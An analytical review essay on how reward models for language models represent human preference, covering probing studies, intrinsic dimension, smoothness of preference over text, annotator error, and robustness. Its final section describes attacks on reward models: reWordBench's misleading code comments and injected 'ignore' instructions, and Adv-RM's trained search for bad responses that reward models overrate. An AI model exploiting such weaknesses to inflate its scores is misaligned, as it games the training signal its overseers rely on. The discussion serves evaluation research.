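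Disagreement between annotators can also hide strong features. In Community Alignment, annotators disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. If the two groups had been the same size and had equally strong preferences, a regression on everyone's choices would have shown an average effect of zero for formatting.

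## What probes find inside reward models

The features in the previous section came from the texts that people compared. A trained reward model may weight those features differently or depend on others, so researchers also examine its representations directly.

### Reading a property and using it

Probing for preference usually starts from pairs. At each layer, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) subtracts the rejected response's representation from the chosen one's, then trains a logistic regression to distinguish these differences, labeled 1, from their negatives, labeled 0. The regression finds weights w that make w·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)) positive when people chose y₁, where φ(x, y) is the representation of response y to prompt x. A linear reward head does the same, so a preference probe is a reward head fitted to a frozen network.

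The pair probe in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) only scores each response and subtracts one score from the other. The paper's first version concluded that preference was "predominantly relational" because this probe did far better than a probe on single responses. But when both probes ranked the same pairs, they picked the preferred response 61.5% and 60.8% of the time, a difference that could be chance.

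Even when a probe finds a property, the score may not depend on it. Suppose φ has two entries, accuracy and warmth, and the reward head's weights on them are 0 and 1. A probe could recover accuracy perfectly, yet correcting a factual error would leave the score unchanged.

At the final layer, we can check this by comparing the property's direction v with w. If they are at right angles, moving the representation along v can't change the score. At earlier layers, researchers have to intervene, because later layers may turn v into something that affects the score. One method is to subtract the representation's component along v, run the remaining layers and measure the change in the score. Another is activation patching, which copies one layer's output from a run on one response into a run on another. A large change shows that the score depends on what the researchers altered, but a small change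 is less conclusive because other parts of the network may compensate.

One control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. An untrained network's representation still depends on the words in the text, so a probe with thousands of weights might recover a simple property such as length from it. If the probe does no better on the trained network, training doesn't explain the probe's success.

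### Six qualities in MRMBench

*Probing Preference Representations* introduces MRMBench, a set of probing tasks for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, the researchers freeze a reward model, train a linear classifier on about 10,000 to 15,000 labeled responses and test it on about 1,000 more. The easier version uses two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless".

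Probes on a reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 79.6% accurate on average, compared with 75.2% for the baseline chat model. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 90.9% on harmlessness, but by only 2 to 5 points on the other five qualities. Most of what the probes detect was therefore already present in the baseline. It may not have come from pretraining, though, because chat models also go through preference training, and one sentence in the paper describes the baselines as trained reward models.

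Some of the scores may not reflect what the reward models represent. Probes on five models, with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. They probably gave almost every response the more common label. If so, a probe with no information about the responses would score the same.

The researchers also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons each, then used each one to train a language model. For every quality, probe accuracy correlated with the language model's win rate at above 0.8. But more data probably improved both the probes and the scores, so the correlation could arise even if the scores used none of the probed directions.

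MRMBench's "inference-time probing" is meant to identify which qualities a score relies on. It groups the representations of labeled responses into clusters and measures how far a new response lies from each cluster's center. MRMBench treats a short distance to the harmlessness centers as evidence that the score relies on harmlessness. But the distance depends on every entry of φ, while the score depends only on the component along w. A response about bombs could therefore lie near the "harmful" center even if harm had no effect on its score.

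The distances are still useful for spotting unreliable scores. The language model's win rate was 62.5% when the researchers discarded responses far from every center during reinforcement learning, 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random, and 57.3% when they discarded none.

### When a label doesn't fit its direction

Some reward models compute labeled scores. ArmoRM computes 19, with labels such as "helpfulness" and "verbosity", and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. Each score is a weighted sum of the entries of the final representation, so a linear probe should be able to predict it whether or not its label is accurate.

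Testing whether a probe's label is accurate requires human judgments of response pairs that differ in the labeled quality and are about equal in others. Without such pairs, a "verbosity" score may measure verbosity and still fail to predict which response people chose, because they chose for other reasons. A "helpfulness" score may predict their choices but actually measure correctness, since better responses tend to be better in several ways.

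Some of the concept labels in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) are doubtful. The paper used contrasting pairs of texts to find directions for six concepts in a Skywork reward model. All six had a cosine similarity with w between 0.245 and 0.340, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional representations would typically be within 0.02 of zero. But adding either the confidence direction or the hedging direction raised the score, even though the two concepts are close to opposites. The two directions probably share something that neither label describes, such as general quality.

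The score rose linearly as Nadaf added more of each direction, and the slope was about 2.9 times the cosine for all six concepts. We would expect this if the additions came near the end of the network, where the score is linear by design, so the straight line may not show that the model represents these concepts linearly.

### What patching shows

A network's final representation is the sum of the vectors that its components add. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per component, equal to w multiplied by that component's vector. Nadaf compared the size of these contributions with the effects of patching the same 64 components. Contribution size was a poor guide to importance as measured by patching, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

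In the Skywork model's helpfulness example, the component with the largest contribution, 5.6 points, was in the last layer, while the component with the largest patching effect, 30.3 points, was in the first layer. Nadaf explains that later layers depend on early ones, while parallel paths can compensate for a missing late component. Such compensation can't explain a small patching effect for the very last component, because only a normalization step follows it. That component may add about the same amount to both responses' scores.

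The averages are rough because these experiments used only one pair per quality, or three per model, but they fit the earlier point that a reward model's complexity is in φ rather than w.

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched between two models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, instead of between two responses. Using 80 pairs from Anthropic's preference dataset, Chaudhury copied one layer at a time from the tuned model into the base model and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The middle layers had the largest effects.

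Chaudhury then predicted these effects from how much each layer's activations differed between the models, using a regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Of layers 0 to 15, only layer 8 kept a non-zero weight. This is weaker evidence of localization than it seems, because such a regression often keeps just one of several correlated predictors, and neighboring layers tend to change together. The weight was also negative, so larger differences at layer 8 went with smaller gains.

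Chaudhury tested for low rank by applying singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to the tuned model's activations at layer 9. Patching in only the top four components produced a mean effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. The four components account for about 15% of the variance according to the paper's text, but the variance ratio in its table is 0.986. If they do contain almost all the variance, we would expect them to reproduce the effect, and the result reveals little about preference in particular.

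Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one model family and part of one dataset, and tests only linear interventions on single layers. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer questions and hold a conversation, so the four components may represent those skills instead of a preference between answers.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that preference training always shifts a model's representations in the same direction. *MetaSteer* (2026) considers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For any two next tokens, one direction in the final representation raises the preferred token's log-probability relative to the other's. This direction generally differs between pairs of tokens, so a single fixed shift only approximates the effect of training.

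### Reward models built on sparse features

Sparse autoencoders are another way to test which features affect a reward model's score. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a LessWrong post about an older reward model with 7 billion parameters, removed features one at a time from dictionaries of about 32,000 features. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Features for web addresses, repeated text and "Thank you. No problem!" also affected scores, but removing them usually explained only part of the score difference between two responses. The search covered only the 2,000 response pairs, out of about 155,000, with the largest score differences, so it probably missed many features.

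Some of these features look more like quirks of the data than considered preferences. A commenter found 940 pairs in the training data where only the rejected response contained an "https://" link, and 199 where only the chosen response did. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalize links, even though most readers would welcome a correct one.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) built a reward model from 256 sparse features, 128 that were active more often in chosen responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. It measured how far a frozen chat model's representation extends along each feature's direction, and trained a small network to turn those measurements into a score. The table shows the reward model's accuracy with Gemma-2-9B.

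| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF (safety) | Red-Teaming (adversarial prompts) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| 256 random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The selected directions keep at least 99% of the full representation's gain over guessing. But random directions keep 93% to 96%, so most of that gain doesn't depend on finding the right features. Projecting vectors onto a few hundred random directions roughly preserves the distances between them, which is often enough to keep good and bad responses apart. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues selected fewer than 256 directions. The three datasets are also narrow, so the result might not extend to preferences across all kinds of prompt.

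*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the autoencoder inside the reward model. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model's layers, converts the final token's representation into sparse features and scores the response with a weighted sum of those features. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model nearly twice its size. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

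A smaller version of SARM scored 62.0 with 48 active features per response and 62.9 with 240, so using far fewer features at once barely lowered the score. But the dictionary contained about 49,000 features, and different responses can activate different ones. SARM is therefore evidence that the local dimension can be low, but it doesn't establish whether the global dimension is.

Zhang and colleagues also increased the weight of a safety feature, which raised the scores of safe answers to dangerous requests and left other scores largely unchanged. In a weighted sum, changing one weight changes the scores only of responses that activate the feature, so the result confirms that the feature is active mainly on safe answers. Its interpretation still depends on GPT-4o's reading of examples. Training also changed the layers below the frozen autoencoder, so a feature may no longer represent what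 it did when the autoencoder learned it.

### The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning

The number of parameters that training must change is another measure of dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured it by restricting training to a random subspace. If θ₀ is the list of a pretrained model's D parameters, training normally adjusts all of them. The restricted version uses

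θ = θ₀ + Pz

where P is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of d numbers, the only ones that training can change. Researchers increase d until the model reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning, and call that value the intrinsic dimension. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) cites a result of 1,861 for BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, on judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

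Some language tasks have a higher dimension. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) reports about 8,000 to 16,000 dimensions for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but 17 million to 67 million for writing one-sentence news summaries. The upper figure is about half the number of parameters in the summarization model, and even that many dimensions were not enough on a second measure of summary quality. Scoring a response may be more like the first task, since both require a judgment rather than new text.

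The 90% rule would be too lenient for preference data. If a fully trained reward model picks the preferred response 70% of the time, the target is 63%. Guessing gets 50%, so a model could meet that target with only 65% of the full model's gain over guessing. A better target would be 68%, which is guessing plus 90% of the full model's gain.

There appears to be no published measurement of this kind for a text reward model. The closest results come from LoRA, which limits the rank of the change to each weight matrix. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) found no significant difference between a reward model trained with rank-128 LoRA and one trained in full. But rank-128 LoRA still trains millions of parameters, so this result is only a loose upper limit.

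In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), the researchers tuned a text-embedding model to match texts by preference instead of topic. Average accuracy was 67.6% at rank 4, 68.7% at rank 16 and 63.8% at rank 64. The researchers attribute the decline to having more parameters than their 750 training examples could constrain. The best rank might be higher with more data, so the peak at 16 doesn't mean that preference has 16 dimensions.

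### Measuring the dimension of a reward model's representations

There also seem to be no direct estimates of the intrinsic dimension of text reward models' representations. The closest work, *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), is on image editing. It compares the effective rank of two reward models' representations, which measures how evenly their variation is spread across directions. Training on written explanations as well as rankings raised both the effective rank and benchmark performance. So the dimension of a representation depends on how the model was trained, even when it has to make the same judgments.

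*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) uses a method of estimating dimension that is suitable for text, the two-nearest-neighbor estimator. It divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor by its distance to its nearest. If the points lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface with roughly even local density, the share of points whose ratio exceeds t is t^(−d). The median ratio is therefore about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.04 in 20. Researchers can estimate d by fitting this curve to the observed ratios, then check the result against the other estimators that *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes.

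To apply this to preference, researchers could sample several thousand responses to one prompt, collect φ for each and estimate d, then repeat for many prompts. Estimating d separately for each prompt would keep differences in topic from affecting the result. Running the same responses through the original language model would show whether reward training had changed the dimension.

This would still measure how responses vary, including in ways that don't affect the score. Researchers would have to separately count the directions that affect the score, and do so at a middle layer, because the final layer always has just one. If ten directions seemed to be enough, they could remove everything else at that layer and check whether the scores stayed about the same.

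### Simple preferences or complex pretraining

If training 200 parameters turned a language model into an excellent reward model, preference might be simple, or pretraining might already have computed the complicated features it depends on, so that fine-tuning only had to select them. The "elephant" objection is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

Comparing different models on the same task is one way to separate the task's simplicity from the model's existing ability. *PMSS* (2024) summarizes Aghajanyan and colleagues' finding that larger pretrained models often have lower intrinsic dimensions. Morris and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, where larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95% of their peak performance. Qwen models also needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every size. The problems were the same for every model, so the dimension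 must partly reflect what each model could already do.

A task's intrinsic dimension also depends on the training data. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) finds that it falls when the model learns from effective step-by-step reasoning. *Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that pretraining could make small updates sufficient by leaving the model in a broad region of good parameter settings, where only a few directions matter for each new task. None of this work measured human preference, but there is no obvious reason preference would be an exception.

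SARM provides more direct evidence by attaching an autoencoder at different layers of a 28-layer model and always computing the reward as a weighted sum of sparse features. Training could adjust all the layers below the autoencoder. The reward model scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2 with the autoencoder at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10, 62.5 at layer 14 and 64.2 at layer 21. If these preferences were a simple function of the words, seven layers would probably have been enough.

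Studies are less decisive about how much preference information models have before reward training. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that pretrained models already encode enough to help label new preference data. An earlier protocol in the *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* experiments gave 55.5% accuracy for a base model and at most 57.0% after further training. The small gain is consistent with pretraining supplying most of the preference information, but at these accuracies the probes detected very little of people's preferences in either model.

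*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that a linear reward model predicted 66% of choices in Anthropic's data, while a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 predicted 62%. GPT-2 is a weak network from 2019, so this mainly shows that adjusting every parameter of such a network may not help much. A strong reward model could still capture preferences that a linear model misses.

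The answer probably depends on which quality of the text people are judging. A short program could detect links, bulleted lists or a closing "No problem!", so a preference for or against them is simple even without pretraining. Checking a medical dose, a legal argument and a proof would take far more than a short program, but a single direction might separate right from wrong answers in a model that had learned all three subjects.

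Researchers could test this with copies of one language model saved at different stages of pretraining, plus an untrained copy as a control. They would turn each copy into a reward model by training the same 200 parameters on the same comparisons, then test it separately on pairs that differ in formatting and pairs that differ in correctness. Simple preferences should be learnable from the earliest copies. If accuracy on the correctness pairs rose only as the copies learned the subject matter, the small update would depend on complexity acquired in pretraining.

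## What "smooth" can mean for text

The usual way to make smoothness precise is the Lipschitz condition. A function f satisfies it if there is a number L such that, for any two inputs a and b,

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L × d(a, b)

where d(a, b) is the distance between a and b. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the function's value per unit of distance. As the definition in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes explicit, the inputs must come with a distance. Texts don't have an obvious one, and whether preference is smooth depends on which distance we choose.

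### Counting edits

The simplest distance is the number of characters or words that differ. Any score with a limited range is Lipschitz under this distance, so only the size of L matters. Two different texts are always at least one edit apart, so if scores run from −10 to 10, for example, L can't exceed 20.

For considered preference, L is large. If correcting a paracetamol dose from 400 milligrams to 180, a change of two characters, raises an answer's score by 5 points, then L is at least 2.5 points per character. The condition then allows two answers that differ in 100 characters to be 250 points apart, so it rules out almost nothing. Inserting "not" into "It is safe to take this with alcohol" can also reverse a considered preference, while rewording a whole paragraph may leave it unchanged.

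*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) measures how easily edits change a judgment of a text. Its "block sensitivity" is roughly the number of separate parts of the text that could each flip the judgment if only that part were rewritten. To calculate it, the researchers use a language model to propose likely replacements for each part, measure how much the judgment varies across those replacements, and add up the results for all the parts. A review calling a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive" has a sensitivity of 0.93, because the researchers found only one part whose replacement could make the review negative. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" has three such parts and a sensitivity of 1.88.

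Sensitivity was low for judging whether a review is positive and much higher for judging whether one passage implies another. The difference remained when people labeled the rewritten texts, so the models weren't its only cause. Preference over text involves both kinds of judgment. Warmth is usually spread over many words, so one edit rarely removes it, but correctness can depend on a single word. Considered preference is therefore probably much smoother for some prompts than for others.

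### Distance between representations

With a linear reward head, the score is automatically smooth in the representation φ:

|w·φ(x, y₁) − w·φ(x, y₂)| ≤ |w| × |φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)|

Here |w| is the length of the weight vector w. The two sides are equal when the representations differ only along w, so the Lipschitz constant is |w|. This holds even for a reward head with random weights, so it isn't evidence about preference. The constant also depends on the scale of φ. Multiplying φ by 10 and dividing w by 10 leaves every score unchanged but makes the constant ten times smaller.

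The inequality also doesn't limit how far a small edit moves φ. If changing 400 to 180 moves φ a long way, the score can jump. Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretrained models succeed partly because a low-sensitivity function can compute the answer from their representations. The sharp distinctions can therefore be in φ even when the reward head is smooth.

It is a real assumption, by contrast, that considered preference is smooth in φ. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025), which creates synthetic training data for reward models in representation space, uses a more general condition called Hölder continuity:

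|r(e₁) − r(e₂)| ≤ L × |e₁ − e₂|^α, with α above 0 and at most 1

When α is 1, this is the Lipschitz condition. When α is 1/2, representations 0.01 apart can differ in score by up to 0.1L instead of 0.01L. If a network places the two paracetamol answers 0.01 apart and their considered scores differ by 5 points, L must be at least 500 for α = 1 and 50 for α = 1/2. With constants that large, you can infer little about the scores of a text's neighbors from its own score.

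### Distance in meaning

The texts with 400 and 180 milligrams are arguably far apart in meaning, however similar they look. If we define the distance between two texts as the difference in their considered scores, considered preference has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but so would any other function, however erratic, if we used it to define the distance.

We can test the claim only if we fix a distance between texts without looking at preferences. We could ask people how similar two texts are in meaning, but their answers would depend on what they thought the texts were for. Someone checking for plagiarism would call the two paracetamol answers nearly identical, but a pharmacist would not.

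### Average and worst-case smoothness

A single pair of texts can determine the Lipschitz constant. Suppose that changing one critical figure in a 200-word answer shifts the considered score by 5 points, while changing any other word shifts it by 0.05. The average shift is then about 0.07 points, but the largest is 5.

For reward functions that score generated images, *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) divides each change in reward by the distance between the images' internal representations at two steps of generation. The largest ratio was between 0.0018 and 0.0025, depending on the reward function, and most ratios were far smaller. The paper treats the largest ratio as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, but a sample shows only that the constant is at least that large. For example, a random one-word edit to the 200-word answer would miss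 the critical figure 199 times out of 200.

Some theoretical results need smoothness only on average. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models to solve hard problems, assumes that one quantity, averaged over the model's possible continuations, changes by a limited amount per edit. The quantity can still jump for a particular continuation.

Average smoothness may be enough to predict choices between ordinary texts. Worst-case smoothness matters more when training searches for high-scoring text, because the search can find rare edits that raise the score sharply.

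### Scores and choice probabilities

Annotators' choices provide evidence about probabilities, which can be smoother than the scores behind them. The logistic curve never rises by more than 1/4 per point, so if the score is smooth, the probability of beating a fixed alternative is smooth too. But the probability can also be smooth where the score jumps. If a response's lead over the alternative jumps from 5 points to 10, its probability of winning rises only from 99.3% to 99.995%.

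Probabilities can also be smooth when every person applies a sharp threshold. Suppose each reader prefers a new email to a standard one only if the new email is below that reader's word limit. If the limits follow a logistic distribution centered on 200 words with a scale of 20, the share of readers who choose an email of n words is

σ((200 − n) / 20)

That is 73% at 180 words, 50% at 200 and 27% at 220. A Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly with a score that falls by 0.05 points per word, although each reader's preference changes abruptly at a word limit. One reader whose limit varied in the same way from day to day would produce the same curve.

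### Smoothness along a response

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) studies a different kind of smoothness, across the tokens of one response. A reward model can output a score after every token, but ordinary training uses only the last score, and the earlier ones are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds one penalty for differences between the scores at neighboring tokens and another for differences between each earlier score and the last. The penalties are meant to make every score equal the expected final score, given the text so far.

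With Llama 3.1 8B, the average squared change from one token to the next fell from 9.18 to 0.06. The reward model's accuracy at picking the better response from only the first half of each rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while its accuracy on whole responses hardly changed.

Even an ideal score of this kind should jump at a decisive token. If a response is equally likely to give the right dose, worth 4 points, or a wrong one, worth −4, the expected score is 0 until the dose appears, then rises or falls by 4. In Nikulkov's example, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 where 8 belongs, and the score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers. Too much smoothing also reduced accuracy on whole responses, from 92.6% to 87.3% at the strongest setting in a separate test of the neighboring-token penalty alone.

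This kind of smoothness compares a response with its own earlier parts, so it doesn't limit the difference in score between the list with 8 and the list with 10.

### How people judge small changes

People often miss small changes that matter. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a language model write two similar factual answers to each of 100 prompts. They planted one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, in one answer and tried to leave its style unchanged. Three annotators called 18% of pairs ties on average. When they chose an answer, they picked the more accurate one 77% of the time.

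Together, these figures mean that annotators chose correctly in about 63% of all cases and wrongly in 19%. They noticed the errors only about 44% of the time, assuming that those who missed them declared a tie or guessed. Checking facts can help. On the same pairs, giving a simple GPT-4o judge tools that included web search raised its agreement with the correct answer from 63% to 81%.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared errors with other flaws. They used GPT-4 to write 12 kinds of answer to 40 general questions, then had crowdworkers and 20 better-educated annotators compare them. The table shows the expected win rate of a correct answer of about 100 words, calculated from the ratings, with a tie counted as half a win.

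| Correct answer compared with | Crowdworkers | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| An answer with one minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| An answer with several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| A correct answer half as long | 67% | 68% |

Crowdworkers penalized brevity more than several major errors. The panel did the opposite, but it judged only 200 comparisons, so its figures are rough. The answers also differed in ways other than their errors. Some minor errors, such as naming a meditation teacher who doesn't exist, might hardly affect people's preferences, even after careful thought.

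Readers can miss an error even when warned to expect one. The "Moses illusion" is named after the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" In the Bible, it was Noah who took them. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 98 students 40 questions, half of them altered in this way. The students answered the altered questions as if nothing were wrong 49% of the time, although they could always choose "can't say" and the instructions warned that some questions had no answer. Some of this was due to lack of knowledge, since a separate group supplied the correct term only 70% of the time. In later experiments, paying for correct answers helped only slightly.

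In Erickson and Mattson's original study of the illusion, using "Nixon" instead of "Moses" eliminated the effect. Both versions change one word and make the question equally unanswerable, so whether people noticed the error depended on how closely the new word was related to the old one, not on the number of edits.

Tone also affected how well crowdworkers spotted factual errors in the study by Hosking and colleagues. They missed more errors in assertive text, even though their instructions were to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The table gives the error rates that the crowdworkers and the researchers reported.

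| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary responses and less than a tenth of those in authoritative ones. More assertive responses also received higher quality ratings (correlation 0.68), although this may be because good responses seemed more assertive.

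People can notice small changes, however. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of answers that were true, subtly fabricated or heavily fabricated. Average ratings fell in that order. A warning about possible inaccuracies slightly lowered the ratings of fabricated answers without significantly affecting those of true ones. These participants had an easier task than most annotators, because they were asked specifically about accuracy. Some of the subtle fabrications also included wording that could have aroused suspicion, such as an added "surprisingly".

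### Sharp preferences and flat records

When some annotators miss a decisive detail, the recorded preference is much flatter than it would be if they had all noticed it. Suppose 99% of parents would choose the correct paracetamol dose if they noticed the error, which is a gap of 4.6 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. If 44% of annotators notice it and the rest choose at random, the correct response wins about 72% of the time (0.44 × 0.99 + 0.56 × 0.5). Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those choices would give a gap of only about 0.9 points. More votes would make the 72% more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 99%.

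Most annotators may even prefer the response with the wrong dose. If 80% of those who miss the error choose that response because it is warmer, it wins most votes unless at least 38% of all annotators notice the error.

A reward model's reaction to an edit is therefore good or bad depending on whether the edit should matter:

| | The score changes | The score stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| **People would change their judgment on reflection** | Correct sensitivity, if the score moves the right way: correcting the dose raises it | Missed difference: the right and wrong doses get the same score |
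| **People would not change their judgment on reflection** | Spurious sensitivity: replacing "Certainly" with "Of course" lowers the score | Correct stability: the same replacement has no effect |

Making a reward model smoother everywhere can reduce spurious sensitivity while causing more missed differences. In tests that rely on recorded preferences, a missed difference can also look like correct stability. If annotators overlook the wrong dose, a reward model that overlooks it too will match their preferences.

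## How reward models respond to small changes and to attack

Reward models make two mistakes. Rewording a response often changes its score, while adding an error may barely change it.

### Edits that shouldn't change the ranking

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to pairs of responses from RewardBench, which labels one response in each pair as better. Some edits, such as adding stray quotation marks, make a text slightly worse, so a lower score isn't necessarily a mistake. Wu and colleagues therefore usually edited both responses in the same way and checked whether the reward model still ranked the better one higher.

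Some transformations use fixed templates that keep the meaning, such as appending a made-up web address. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, machine paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back. These can accidentally change the meaning, as when converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". The remaining transformations target mathematics, Python code or safety, and many add a misleading cue without changing which response is better.

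Wu and colleagues tested ten models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven score each response separately, and three are language models that compare two responses directly. The table shows some of the larger drops in accuracy.

| Transformation | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 75% |
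| Replace letters with look-alike characters | InternLM2-20B | 88% | 53% |
| Swap the formats in which the right and wrong mathematical answers appear | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 73% |
| Put the better response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 44% |
| Label each line of correct code "bad" and each line of faulty code "good" | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |
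| Add a prompt designed to elicit harmful answers | Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 91% | 8% |

All ten models fell below 50%, the accuracy of guessing, on at least one transformation, and eight did so on the misleading code comments. Random errors in the scores would only push accuracy toward 50%, so a result of 10% means that the ranking was driven by a consistent preference for the wrong feature, the comments, rather than by jaggedness in the score.

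Swapping letters for look-alike characters gives better evidence of roughness. Readers can't tell a Latin "e" from a Cyrillic one, but the reward model receives different tokens, and its accuracy fell close to chance. However, the swap changes many tokens, so it is a small edit only to a human reader. Paraphrases are better evidence still, because they resemble the texts that reward models normally score.

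Other results are less relevant. GRM-Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 92% to 19% when the prompt was written in a simple letter-shifting code, but most people couldn't judge answers to a coded prompt either. QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 75% to about 80% when the texts contained typos. Its original rankings may have depended on details that the typos disrupted.

Changes in meaning probably don't explain all of the damage from paraphrasing. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that 39 of 40 manually checked GPT-4.1 paraphrases kept the original response's meaning. The exception came from a prompt with only one correct answer. Wu and colleagues used a different paraphrasing model and made only small manual checks, so a larger share of their paraphrases could have changed the meaning.

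Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, found similar problems in a larger set of 26 reward models. They measured confidence, the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins. Translating chat responses into another language significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms lowered that of 20. Some of the lost confidence may be reasonable, since a badly chosen synonym can make a good response worse.

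The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. Zang and colleagues attribute this to the more objective criteria in those subjects. Another possible reason is that many reward models are poor at telling correct from incorrect mathematics, so their confidence is already low and can't fall as far.

### What training on paraphrases repairs

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For each response y with a human rating s, they generated a paraphrase y′ and minimized the average of

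(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term makes the score match the rating. The second penalizes any difference between the two versions' scores, and α sets the size of the penalty. The table compares this model with one trained on the ratings alone.

| RewardBench subset | Standard, original texts | Standard, transformed | Paraphrase-trained, original texts | Paraphrase-trained, transformed |
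|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

With paraphrase training, the gap in accuracy between original and transformed texts on difficult chat shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. Slightly more than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point drop in accuracy on the original texts, and the rest from a 3.6-point rise on the transformed ones. On safety, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on both the original and the transformed texts.

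Training on paraphrases also helped with quite different transformations. On difficult chat, the average fall caused by these other transformations shrank from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the fall from paraphrasing hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4). The training also helped modestly beyond the benchmark. When Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, a language model judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's picks in up to 59% of cases.

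### Searching for bad responses with high scores

The edits above were the same for every reward model. An attacker can instead search for text that one model overrates. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) did this with a method called Adv-RM, which used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target reward model scored above an ordinary response but that a second reward model scored very low. The second model's low score was a sign that the response might be bad.

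Human judges then compared the attacks with ordinary responses. An attack succeeded if the target reward model ranked it above the ordinary response and the judges ranked it below. The table shows success rates for Adv-RM and for TextFooler, an older method that replaces words with synonyms. Each rate is based on about 50 examples.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
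| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

Typical Adv-RM responses would probably succeed less often, because Bukharin and colleagues selected the most promising ones. In a simulated version of the test, this selection raised the success rate from 73% to 93%. Language model judges also disagreed about how often the attacks succeeded. Llama 405B counted only 24% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as successful, perhaps because some of them fooled it too.

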